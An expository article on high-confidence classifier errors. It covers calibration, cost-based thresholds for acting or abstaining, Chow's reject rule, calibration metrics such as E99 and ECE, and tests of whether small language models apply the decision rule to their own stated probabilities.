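# High-confidence classifier errors when mistakes are expensive

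## What a high-confidence error is

A high-confidence error is a wrong prediction to which a classifier assigned a high probability of being right. Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort customer messages. A customer writes that a stranger has changed her account password and that two charges on her statement are not hers. The classifier returns "billing, 0.99". The software acts without review on any prediction above 0.95, so it sends the message to billing, where a clerk will open it on Monday, and the security team never sees it.

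The harm from a high-confidence error depends on what the software does with the prediction. Misfiling a message usually wastes a few minutes. But when the software wrongly freezes a payment or clears a medical scan, a few such errors may do more harm than thousands of correct predictions do good. Anyone deciding whether software may act alone therefore needs to know what a confidence score of 0.99 means and how many errors it allows for.

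### Terms

A *classifier* is a program that assigns an input to one of a set of classes, here the billing, technical support and account security queues. It computes a raw *score* for each class. Most neural classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Raw scores of 5, 0 and −1 become about 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the prediction's *confidence*. Softmax guarantees only that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Checking whether predictions with a confidence of 0.991 are correct 99.1% of the time requires comparing them with actual outcomes.

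*Calibration* is agreement between the two. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, write the condition as

E[correct | confidence = c] = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

When a classifier is calibrated, a share c of the predictions it makes at confidence c is correct. Of 1,000 messages sorted at 0.99, it gets 990 right, and of 1,000 sorted at 0.70, it gets 700 right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that it does not show whether any single answer is correct. The message about the stolen account may be one of the ten sorted wrongly at 0.99.

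*Overconfidence* means that a smaller share of predictions is correct than the stated confidence implies. Suppose that only 960 of the 1,000 messages at 0.99 reached the right queue. The gap is only three percentage points, but there are 40 errors where the confidence implied 10. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore argue for comparing the gap with 1 − c, the error rate implied by a confidence of c. A five-point shortfall raises the error rate from 45% to 50% at confidence 0.55, but doubles it from 5% to 10% at 0.95. Underconfidence is the opposite, such as 950 correct answers out of 1,000 at a stated confidence of 0.80. It wastes reviewers' time but does not produce more wrong actions than the confidence implies.

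*Abstention* means declining to act on a prediction and passing the case to a person, another model or a safe default. With an acceptance threshold of 0.95, the software might act on 800 of 1,000 messages and hand 200 to a clerk. Its coverage is then 80%, and if 12 of the 800 went to the wrong queue, its accepted error rate is 1.5%. Raising the threshold reduces wrong actions but sends more correct answers to review. Brom notes that statistics cannot determine which is worse, a wrong action or an unnecessary review. That depends on the action, and whoever is responsible for the process has to decide. Once they have weighed the two, they can calculate a break-even confidence, below which abstaining is better than acting.

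*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a classifier and the data it receives in use. Brom tested an open model that correctly classified 97.3% of clean Portuguese requests to a digital assistant. When he added ordinary typing noise (typos in a tenth of the words, swapped words, and missing accents and punctuation), accuracy fell to 93.9%, raising errors per 1,000 requests from 27 to 61. People in a hurry often type this way, so a classifier tested only on clean text will be subject to distribution shift as soon as it goes into service.

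### Typed decision models

Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns a new kind of classifier, the typed decision model. The caller supplies a state (a message, a contract, a patient record), a question about it and a list of options described in text, and the model returns a probability for each option. A conventional classifier has its classes built into its weights, with one output for each, so adding a class means retraining. With a typed decision model, the caller can add an option by adding a line of text to the request. A language model can also handle changing options, but it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a caller who wants a probability for each option has to reconstruct it from the token probabilities. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, a review of the first 28 papers on the subject, regard the probability as the main product,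 because software is supposed to set thresholds on it and use it to decide which cases to escalate. They trace the parts of the design to older work and find no evidence so far that the typed output by itself makes answers more accurate.

Most of these papers test Jev, a model that TypeSafe released on 15 September 2026 and offers only as a hosted service. Laya is an alternative with published weights. According to a conference page, AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe aims to train Jev so that answers given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. The company has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward, so outsiders can judge this claim only by the model's output. Their first results are mixed. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an average gap of only 0.028 between confidence and accuracy over 279,925 multiple-choice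 answers. In controlled probability experiments, Duan, Lin and colleagues (*General Decision Models*, 2026) found that decision models could often pick the most likely outcome while substantially overstating its probability.

There is a trap in the vocabulary. Beside the probabilities, Jev returns a field named "confidence" that is not the probability of the chosen option. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula, with K for the number of options and p for the largest probability:

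confidence field = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This field is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. A probability of 0.90 becomes 0.80 with two options and 0.875 with five. With two options, a threshold of 0.90 on this field therefore requires a probability of 0.95. Laya's field of the same name uses a different formula, based on how widely the probabilities spread over all the options. Brom proves that with three or more options, Laya's field can rank cases in a different order from the top probability, so one can't be converted into the other. Calibration, as defined above, refers to the probability of the chosen option.

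### Errors that calibration permits, and errors in excess

People who complain about confident errors may mean that the classifier was wrong at 0.99 at all, or that it is wrong at 0.99 more than 1% of the time. Some errors are consistent with good calibration. At exactly 0.99, 10 in 1,000 predictions should be wrong, so a company that sorts 100,000 messages a month at this level should expect about 1,000 of them in the wrong queue. A classifier that made no errors over that many messages would also be miscalibrated, because its confidence would be too low. If 40 in 1,000 messages are sorted wrongly, that is 30 more than expected, but nothing distinguishes those 30 from the other 10.

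*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) used this distinction to criticize earlier research on searching for confident errors. Those searches counted every error above a set confidence, typically 0.65 for a choice between two classes. But 30% of predictions made at 0.70 confidence should be wrong, so a search could find many errors by chance without revealing any weakness in the classifier. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) had already reported that a search that simply chose the most uncertain predictions outperformed its rivals, and attributed this to a flaw in how the searches were scored.

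Bennette and colleagues instead divide the errors found by the errors expected, and call the result the Standardized Discovery Ratio:

ratio = (number of wrong predictions) / (sum of 1 − confidence over the predictions checked)

Among 200 predictions made at 0.99 confidence, the expected number of errors is 2. If a check finds 12, the ratio of observed to expected errors is 6. If the predictions are a random sample, a ratio that would average above 1 over repeated samples proves that the classifier is overconfident at some confidence level. If someone chose them by looking for errors, a high ratio only suggests overconfidence, because the search favours cases that are likely to be wrong.

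When there are few errors, it is hard to tell whether they exceed what calibration permits. TypeSafe writes that outcomes given probability 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time", but adds that such rates describe groups of predictions. Brom checked this on requests to a digital assistant. Of the answers to which Jev gave probability 1.00, 724 of 728 were right in Portuguese and 776 of 780 in English. These results contradict TypeSafe's statement if 1.00 means exactly 1, but Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 upwards. At 0.995, calibration permits 3.6 errors in 728 answers, and Brom concludes that the four errors are compatible with calibration. However, the 95% interval for accuracy in Portuguese runs from 98.60% to 99.85%, so the error rate could also be nearly three times what 0.995 permits.

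Excess errors and permitted errors need different remedies. Correcting the confidences can reduce excess errors, because a prediction formerly at 0.99 may come out at 0.96 and fall below a strict threshold. The same correction doesn't reduce permitted errors, because their confidences were already accurate. Reducing them takes a higher threshold, a better model or more information about each case, and sometimes none of these is enough. Brom proves that no rule for accepting predictions can raise accuracy above the limit set by the input. If 60% of messages that read only "it happened again" belong to billing and the rest to security, no classifier that sees just the text will sort them correctly more than 60% of the time.

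An average that looks calibrated can also hide excess errors. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 messages classified at 0.99 are in English and 100 are in Portuguese, and the classifier gets 2 of the English and 8 of the Portuguese messages wrong. Overall, 99% are right, which matches the stated confidence, but the error rate for Portuguese is 8%, eight times what the confidence implies. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* reports a milder version of this problem. Jev's pooled multiple-choice figure is good, but over eight sets of yes/no questions its mean probability of "yes" was 0.465 when the true share was 0.518. On tasks where several labels can apply at once, Jev instead gave "yes" too much probability.

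### Known and unknown unknowns

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) divide a model's errors into known unknowns, which it makes at low confidence, and unknown unknowns, which it makes at high confidence. They credit the terms to Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. Their example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in these pictures, so the classifier may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence, because a white dog is not a borderline case when judged by colour alone. It would get other white dogs wrong in the same way. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors with such a cause cluster in particular regions of the data rather than occurring at random.

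A review process that covers only doubtful cases handles known unknowns well but misses other errors. At the sorting desk with its threshold of 0.95, clerks see 200 of every 1,000 messages and correct, say, 50 of them. No one is assigned to check the 800 accepted messages, 12 of which are misfiled. The desk's records then list 50 errors below the threshold and none above it, which a manager could easily take as proof that the threshold works. Retraining on the corrected messages may not help much either, because they come from the ambiguous cases and need not resemble the 12. Lakkaraju and colleagues make the same objection to active learning, which typically has people label the lowest-confidence examples. Active learning was built for known unknowns, and they argue that it cannot discover unknown unknowns.

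Complaints will reveal some of the 12, but they are less likely to reveal an error when the wrong prediction leads to inaction. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2022) studies models that predict which students in online courses will succeed. If such a model confidently predicts that a struggling student will succeed, the instructor may not step in, and no complaint may connect the student's later failure to the prediction.

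The term "unknown unknown" covers both permitted and excess errors, and the confidence level used to define it varies. The early searches used a cut-off of 0.65, so a prediction could count as confident even when calibration allowed it to be wrong about one time in three. A count of unknown unknowns means little without the confidence level and the number of errors permitted at that level. Getting such a count by checking accepted cases at random takes many labels. If 12 of 800 accepted messages are in the wrong queue, a random check of 40 will miss all 12 more than half the time. Some researchers have therefore developed methods that search for these errors directly.

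## Turning the cost of errors into a rule for acting

A confidence of 0.95 is high enough to act on if a mistake costs about as much as a correct action earns, but far too low if a mistake costs a hundred times as much. A short calculation from the costs gives the confidence at which acting and abstaining are worth the same, but its assumptions can fail in exactly the cases where errors are most expensive.

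### The break-even confidence

Suppose a bank has frozen some payments on suspicion of fraud, and a classifier predicts which of them are legitimate. The bank earns a $1 fee if it releases a legitimate payment and loses $99 if it releases a fraudulent one. It neither earns nor loses money on a payment that stays frozen.

In general terms, let a right action gain 1, a wrong one lose u, and abstaining be worth 0. Then u is the cost ratio, which is 99 for the bank. If the prediction is right with probability p, acting has an expected value of

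p × 1 − (1 − p) × u = p(1 + u) − u

Acting is better than abstaining when this value is above 0, which happens when

p > u / (1 + u)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. Li, Xu and colleagues (2019) use the same threshold in *Operational Calibration*, a study of classifiers applied to unfamiliar data. In their example, the loss is four times the gain, so nobody should act on a confidence below 0.8. For the bank, one wrong release cancels the fees from 99 right ones, so the break-even confidence is 99/100, or 0.99.

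The p in this rule is the real probability of being right. The bank's software has only the classifier's confidence, which can replace p only to the extent that the classifier is calibrated.

### When doing nothing also costs something

A frozen payment can wait, but in many decisions holding back is itself a possible mistake. A college that offers support to students at risk of dropping out wastes money if the student would have stayed anyway, and loses much more if it does nothing and the student leaves. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, write the rule for such cases with two costs. Acting when the event does not happen (a false positive) costs c_FP, and holding back when it does happen (a false negative) costs c_FN. If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and holding back has an expected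 cost of p × c_FN. Acting is cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The bank's rule is a special case in which c_FN is 1, because leaving a legitimate payment frozen gives up the gain of 1, and c_FP is u, because releasing a fraudulent payment costs u.

One of their test cases is a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine first-year courses. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support whenever the probability of dropping out exceeds 100/1,100, or 0.091. Here p is now the probability of the event, which can differ from the confidence of the prediction. A classifier that puts the risk of dropping out at 0.12 predicts "will stay" with a confidence of 0.88, and the college should still offer support. It should leave the student alone only when the confidence in "will stay" exceeds 0.909. The expensive high-confidence error here is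 a wrong "will stay", which leads to no action.

With more classes or more possible actions, the costs form a matrix with one entry for each action and each true class. Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana give a worked case in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2022). In their story, a factory uses a classifier to sort electronic components into long-lasting and short-lived ones, which go into different devices. The gain or loss for each component, in dollars, is:

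| | Component is long-lasting | Component is short-lived |
|---|---|---|
| Used as long-lasting | +15 | −335 |
| Used as short-lived | −35 | +165 |

The rule is to multiply each entry in a row by the probability of its column, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. The wrong choice is 500 dollars worse than the right one for a short-lived component and 50 dollars worse for a long-lasting one. The factory should therefore use a component as long-lasting only if the probability that it is long-lasting exceeds 500/550, or about 0.909.

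The same matrix can be used to rank classifiers. Multiplying each entry by the share of components that fall into it and adding the results gives the average gain per component. One of the factory's two candidates sorts 62% of components correctly and the other 75%, yet the first earns an average of 3.50 dollars per component and the second loses 3.50. The more accurate classifier puts more short-lived components into long-lasting devices (18% of all components, against 15%), and at 335 dollars each, the extra errors cost more than it gains elsewhere. Dyrland and colleagues argue that this average is the only acceptable measure for comparing classifiers on a given problem. Precision, the F1 measure and several other popular measures rank the classifier that loses money higher.

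### A price for review

When a classifier abstains, someone else usually has to look at the case, which also costs money. C. K. Chow included this cost in a 1957 paper on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques (reprinted in Agrawala, 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). Chow gave each outcome a loss: w_c for a correct reading, w_r for a rejected one and w_m for a misreading. He noted that designers usually set the loss much higher for a misreading than for a rejection, because undetected errors concern them most.

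The derivation takes two lines. If the most probable character has probability p, accepting it has an expected loss of p × w_c + (1 − p) × w_m, and rejecting it has a loss of w_r. Accepting is better when

p > (w_m − w_r) / (w_m − w_c)

With w_c = −1, w_r = 0 and w_m = u, the threshold is u/(1 + u) again. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) states Chow's rule in a more recent form, with a loss of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and λ for rejection. The threshold is then 1 − λ.

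Suppose the bank can pass a doubtful payment to a clerk, who costs $0.50 per case and always decides correctly. If the payment is legitimate, the bank earns its fee whether the software or the clerk releases it, so the fee no longer affects the choice between them. Releasing the payment automatically saves $0.50 but loses $99 if the payment is fraudulent. With w_c = 0, w_r = 0.50 and w_m = 99, the threshold is 98.5/99, or about 0.995. This is higher than the earlier 0.99 because review is a better alternative to automatic release than freezing the payment. If the clerk missed a fifth of the fraudulent payments, review would prevent less damage and the threshold would fall to about 0.994. At $5 a case, review would cost more than the fee, so the bank should leave doubtful payments frozen and keep its threshold at 0.99.

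Chow's general rule also lets the loss depend on which mistake the machine makes. Reading a four as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a nine. Suppose a classifier assigns two customer messages to billing with a probability of 0.97, and gives the remaining 0.03 to technical support for one and to account security for the other. If the loss is 5 when a message about a technical problem goes to billing and 500 when a message about a stolen account does, the expected losses are 0.15 and 15. A correct automatic decision gains 1, so the software should act on the first message and send the second to a clerk, though both have the same confidence. To treat them differently, a rule must use the probabilities of all the options, not just the highest one.

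Chow proved that when all misreadings cost the same, no other rule has a lower error rate for the same share of rejections. Any other rule that rejects equally often must accept some classifications that are less likely to be right than ones it rejects. The proof assumes that the machine knows the true probabilities, which Chow conceded are usually hard to estimate realistically. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, a paper from 2000, showed that the rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

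Errors in the probabilities also affect forecasts of the error rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed how to calculate the optimal rule's error rate from how often it rejects at each threshold. The calculation uses only the classifier's probabilities, so it can be done without knowing the correct answers. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell tried this in 1972 on classifiers whose parameters were estimated from a limited sample, and the calculated error rates were lower than the real ones.

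### What a small overconfidence costs

The expected value of acting also equals (1 + u) × (p − break-even confidence), so any error in p causes an error 1 + u times as large in the expected value.

Suppose the bank, with u = 99, has a payment that the classifier calls legitimate with a confidence of 0.995. If 99.5% of such predictions are correct, releasing the payment is worth 0.995 − 0.005 × 99, or +$0.50 on average. If only 98% are correct, it is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 99, or −$1.00. Over 1,000 such releases, the bank would expect 5 frauds and a $500 profit but would average 20 frauds and a $1,000 loss. Yet the gap between 99.5% and 98% would look small on most calibration plots.

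The next table repeats the calculation for three cost ratios. In each row, the classifier's confidence is halfway between break-even and certainty, so acting has an expected value of +0.50 if that confidence is accurate.

| Cost ratio u | Break-even confidence | Stated confidence | Overconfidence that cancels the gain | Value per action if accuracy is 0.015 below the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
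| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.35 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | −1.00 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | −14.50 |

A gap of one and a half percentage points hardly matters at a cost ratio of 9, but at 999 it turns a gain of half a unit into a loss of more than 14. In all three rows the gain disappears when the real error rate is twice the stated one, which supports Martin-Maroto and colleagues' argument for comparing the gap with 1 − c. Jev's rounding to two decimals also matters at a cost ratio of 999, because only some of the predictions it returns as 1.00 would be worth acting on, and the caller can't tell which.

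### Why calibrated errors need no extra penalty

If the confidences are accurate and the losses add up, the break-even confidence already accounts for every error the classifier will make, so the prospect of some high-confidence errors is not in itself a reason to stop acting. The bank that releases 1,000 payments, each with a true 0.995 probability of being legitimate, loses $495 to five frauds and earns $995 in fees. Stopping the releases because of the five frauds would leave the bank $500 poorer.

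Aiming for fewer confident errors can reduce the total gain. Suppose the bank has 1,000 payments at a true confidence of 0.999 and another 1,000 at 0.992. Releasing only the first group should lead to one fraud and a net gain of $900. Releasing the second group too should add eight frauds, with $992 in fees and $792 in losses. High-confidence errors would rise from one to nine, but the net gain would rise to $1,100.

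Li and colleagues' "loss due to confidence error" measures wrong actions and missed opportunities on the same scale. It is the average difference between what a user gains and what they would gain if they knew in advance which predictions were right. Each wrong action adds the cost ratio, u, to the shortfall, since the fully informed user would have abstained, and each correct prediction that the software does not act on adds 1. At the sorting desk described earlier, 12 accepted messages were in the wrong queue, and clerks received 150 messages that the classifier had right. At a cost ratio of 99, the total shortfall is 12 × 99 + 150, or 1,338, and the 12 confident errors account for 89% of it. At a cost ratio of 9, the total is 258, and they account for 42%. The measure's name is a little misleading, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a shortfall when its confidence scores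 give the proportion of predictions that are wrong but don't identify which ones.

The objection is therefore correct when confidences are accurate and the total loss is the sum of the individual losses. In that case, there is no reason to penalize an error once in the cost ratio and again for having been confident. However, several common situations violate one or the other of these conditions.

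### Overconfidence in part of the data

When an average hides a group's excess errors, it can also hide a loss on that group. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages sorted at 0.99 confidence, the classifier got 2 of the 900 English messages and 8 of the 100 Portuguese ones wrong. At a cost ratio of 99, the whole batch breaks even, gaining 990 and losing 990. But the English messages gain 898 and lose 198, a net gain of 700, while the Portuguese messages gain 92 and lose 792, a net loss of 700. The company could keep the 700 gained on English messages by sending every Portuguese message to a clerk. A single confidence threshold can't separate the two groups, because the classifier states the same confidence for both.

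Unfamiliar inputs cause a related problem. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish ambiguous inputs, which lie where classes overlap, from novel ones, which lie where there is little or no training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguous inputs well because the overlapping classes share the probability. But a novel input may still get a high probability for one class. For example, a classifier trained on colour would confidently call a white dog a cat. The rule will then accept the input based on a wrong estimate of the expected loss.

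### Losses that ruin

In an expected value, a loss of 5,000 counts exactly 5,000 times as much as a loss of 1, which is reasonable for someone who can absorb the loss and continue. Suppose a small firm with 1,000 in reserve gains 1 from each right action and loses 5,000 from each wrong one, and its classifier is right with a true probability of 0.9999. The break-even confidence is 0.9998, so every action has a positive expected value of about 0.5. But an error within the first 4,000 actions would bankrupt the firm, because its reserve and gains would not yet cover the loss. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9999^4000, or about 33%.

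Decision theory can handle this if the entries in the cost matrix measure how bad each outcome is for the person deciding, and not just the money lost. Dyrland and colleagues point out that the utility of money is usually closer to the logarithm of the amount than to the amount itself. On a logarithmic scale, losing everything is infinitely bad, so the firm with 1,000 in reserve should not act unless it is certain. A firm with 5,100 would have 100 left after one error. Its effective cost ratio would be about 20,000 instead of 5,000, and its break-even confidence about 0.99995, so it should not act at 0.9999 either. The formula is the same as before, but the cost ratio now depends on the firm's reserves.

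Even when each kind of error is assigned the right loss, the expected loss doesn't show whether losses will be frequent and moderate or rare and large. Salako examines this problem for safety-critical systems in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers* (2020). In his model, a correct decision causes no loss, a false alarm causes a moderate loss, and a missed danger causes a large one. He proves that among classifiers with the same expected loss, the one that is most often right is the one whose errors are all missed dangers.

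Suppose a false alarm costs 10 and a missed danger costs 100. One classifier raises a false alarm in 10% of cases and never misses a danger, so it is right 90% of the time. Another misses a danger in 1% of cases and never raises a false alarm, so it is right 99% of the time. Both have an expected loss of 1 per case, so an assessor who looks only at expected loss cannot distinguish them, while one who looks only at accuracy will prefer the second. But the second classifier's errors are all missed dangers, and its losses vary more than three times as much from case to case, with a standard deviation of about 10 compared with 3.

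Salako does not expect to meet these extremes in practice. A single false alarm shows that a classifier is not of the second kind. He is concerned about real classifiers that come close to the second kind, particularly in fields such as medical diagnosis and computer security, where missed dangers are hard to detect and a test may therefore record too few of them. He recommends that assessors estimate the whole distribution of losses. For some systems, the relevant figure would be the probability of making the next n decisions without a failure, which the expected loss does not give.

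### Errors that come together

Calibration determines how many errors to expect, but not when they occur. Suppose the bank releases 1,000 payments a day at a confidence of 0.995. There might be five frauds every day, leaving a daily profit of $500. Or there might be no fraud on 199 days out of 200, while on the other day a new kind of fraud passes the classifier and all 1,000 releases are wrong. In both cases the classifier is right 99.5% of the time and the bank earns $100,000 over the 200 days. But in the second case the bank loses $99,000 in one day, and if that day comes early it needs enough capital to survive the loss.

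The second pattern may also break the assumption that losses add up. A clerk can sort out five misdirected messages in a day, but 1,000 would delay everyone else's messages too, so the total harm would be more than 200 times as great. If confident errors cluster, as Lakkaraju and colleagues assume, a burst of similar inputs will produce a burst of errors. A higher threshold offers little protection if the classifier is equally confident about all of those inputs. Limiting how many similar cases the software may handle before someone checks a sample could protect more.

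### Costs that vary or are uncertain

A single cost ratio is usually an average, and a threshold based on it can be wrong for individual cases. Suppose that 90% of the bank's frozen payments are small, with a loss of $9 if fraudulent, and 10% are large, with a loss of $909. The average loss is $99, which gives a break-even confidence of 0.99, but the small payments break even at 0.90 and the large ones at about 0.9989. At a true confidence of 0.995, releasing a small payment gains $0.95 on average, while releasing a large one loses $3.55. A bank with a single threshold of 0.99 releases both. It also holds back small payments between 0.90 and 0.99, which it should release. The bank can avoid both errors by calculating the threshold from the amount at stake in each case, which is easy when the software has access to the amount.

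Often nobody knows the costs that precisely. If the cost ratio u could be anything from 50 to 200, the break-even confidence lies between 0.980 and 0.995, and a prediction at 0.99 has an expected value of +0.49 if the ratio is 50 and −1.01 if it is 200. Because the expected value is linear in u, one should average the cost ratios and then compute the threshold. If 50 and 200 are equally likely, the average ratio is 125 and the threshold is 0.992. Averaging the two thresholds instead would give 0.988, which is too low. Someone with no particular ratio in mind can average the loss over a range of ratios, as the standard scoring rules for probabilities do.

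Dyrland and colleagues report that even when entries in the matrix are wrong by as much as 20% of the largest entry, the matrix still ranks more pairs of classifiers correctly than the popular measures do. Setting a threshold requires more accurate costs than ranking does. In the factory, 20% of the largest entry is 67 dollars, which is more than the 50-dollar difference between the right and wrong action for a long-lasting component. An error of that size could move the threshold a long way, or even reverse which action is right. When the costs are this uncertain, it is safer to calculate the thresholds for the lowest and highest plausible ratios and send cases that fall between them to review. A company with labelled cases can also choose its threshold by trying several on them, but it still needs the costs to judge which result is best.

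### Language models that ignore their own probabilities

All of this assumes that whatever makes the decision applies the rule. A conventional program will, because the comparison is one line of code. But companies increasingly ask a language model to estimate a probability and choose the action in the same answer, and whether the model applies the rule needs testing.

Yamin and colleagues tested it on six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure, and rewrote each case as prose. They first asked each model five times for only the probability of the event, and averaged the answers. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and the costs of both errors, and asked for a probability and an action. They used five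 pairs of costs, with break-even probabilities from 0.091 to 0.909 that they never stated in the text. They described each pair in eight ways, for example as an insurance purchase, a bet or a decision to intervene. They ran each combination twice, which gave 16,000 decisions for each way of prompting a model.

The design separates two failures. A model may choose an action that does not follow from the probability it gives in the same answer, or it may change that probability when only the stakes have changed.

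When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated, compared with half if they had chosen by coin toss. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models. The other three still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases, whether they were asked to reason step by step or given a worked example. Changing the stakes also shifted the stated probabilities, typically by 0.16 to 0.24 with direct answers, after allowing for random variation between answers. The highest cost ratio in the study was 10, so it does not cover decisions that break even at a probability of 0.99. A shift a tenth as large would be enough to reverse many of those decisions.

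The researchers then trained the models on examples of coherent decisions. Each example paired the model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it, regardless of the true outcome. The training helped most with the types of cost description it had included. Models trained to answer directly contradicted themselves less often in every comparison, including on subjects they had not seen in training, but they still chose the wrong action in 16% to 43% of cases when the type of cost description was new. Training with step-by-step reasoning brought the rate below 2% for the three strongest models on familiar types of description. On unfamiliar types, two of those three and the middle-sized Gemma model did worse than they had with step-by-step prompting alone. This suggests that they had partly learned to recognize the descriptions, not just the rule behind them. Direct training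 also reduced the shift in the probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.12.

These results measure coherence rather than accuracy, so a model that states 0.99, acts accordingly and is right 90% of the time would get a perfect score. Yamin and colleagues note that earlier tests found the most capable models fairly coherent, so the failure rates here apply to the small models that companies run for cost, speed or privacy. As a simple precaution with these models, software can request the probability alone, without mentioning the stakes, and compare it with the break-even confidence in ordinary code. Typed decision models suit this because they return the probabilities as data.

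Code will not detect a missing cost, though, and the threshold cannot be calculated without both costs. In a second experiment, the researchers removed one or both costs from half of the cases and replaced them with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. The right response was to name what was missing and make no decision. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%. The same models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the complete cases, so the researchers split the work between two models. One checked whether both costs were present and passed complete cases to another trained only to decide. For five of the six models, this arrangement gave the best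 overall results, with 88% to 99% of cases handled correctly from start to finish.

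## Measuring high-confidence errors

Applying the break-even rule requires the real probability of being right, and a classifier's stated confidence may be a poor estimate of it. Evaluators can check this by comparing confident predictions with the correct answers and summarizing the result in a metric. Several metrics are in use, and they can give very different impressions of the same classifier because they divide or weight the errors differently.

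### Three denominators

Suppose a company tests a classifier on 1,000 messages whose correct queues it knows, and groups the predictions by confidence:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Errors that the confidence implies | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and above | 400 | 0.996 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 300 | 0.95 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 200 | 0.82 | 36 | 34 |
| Below 0.70 | 100 | 0.60 | 40 | 40 |
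| All | 1,000 | 0.907 | 92.6 | 100 |

If "confident" means 0.99 or above, the classifier made eight confident errors. They are 0.8% of all predictions (8 of 1,000), 2% of confident predictions (8 of 400) and 8% of all errors (8 of 100). A report could call any of these figures the "rate of confident errors".

The share of all predictions that are confident errors gives the volume of harm. At 100,000 messages a month, 0.8% means 800 confident errors. The error rate among confident predictions is the figure to compare with the break-even confidence. At a cost ratio of 99, the highest acceptable error rate is 1%, so 2% is too high. The share of all errors that are confident is the share that will go uncaught if clerks review everything below 0.99, which is 8 in every 100.

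The three measures can also move in different directions. If retraining removes 50 of the 92 errors below 0.99 and changes nothing above it, confident errors rise from 8% to 16% of all errors, although acting on confident predictions is as risky as before. If the classifier instead puts only 100 predictions at 0.99 or above, 4 of them wrong, confident errors fall from 0.8% to 0.4% of all predictions, but the error rate among confident predictions doubles to 4%. Converting one measure into another requires the overall error rate and the share of predictions that are confident. With the original figures, 8% of errors × a 10% error rate ÷ 40% of predictions gives a 2% error rate among confident predictions.

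### E99

*Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li and Hoiem, 2018) uses the second denominator. It introduces E99, the error rate among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.99, as a direct measure of how prone a model is to highly confident errors. Li and Hoiem note that E99 should be below 1% for a calibrated classifier. In the invented test, E99 is 2%.

E99 is easy to explain and to compare with a cost ratio, but an E99 below 1% does not prove that a classifier is calibrated. If the mean confidence of predictions above 0.99 is 0.999, a calibrated classifier would have an error rate of 0.1%, so an E99 of 0.5% would be five times too high. E99 also counts an error at 0.99 confidence the same as one at 0.9999. A classifier can lower its E99 by making few high-confidence predictions, so the figure means little without the number of predictions it is computed from.

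### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

With the four rows of the table as bins, the gaps are 0.016, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.016 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0, or about 0.011. The top row has five times as many errors as its confidence implies, even though most readers would take an ECE of 0.011 for good calibration. If the company acts on the 400 predictions in that row at a cost ratio of 99, it gains 392 from the correct ones and loses 792 on the errors.

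The ECE is low because a gap of 0.016 counts the same at every confidence level, even where high confidence implies few errors. Martin-Maroto and colleagues add that low-confidence bins dominate the average because they hold the most predictions, but whether they do depends on the classifier. In the invented test, the top bin holds the most predictions, and its gap still adds only 0.0064 to the ECE.

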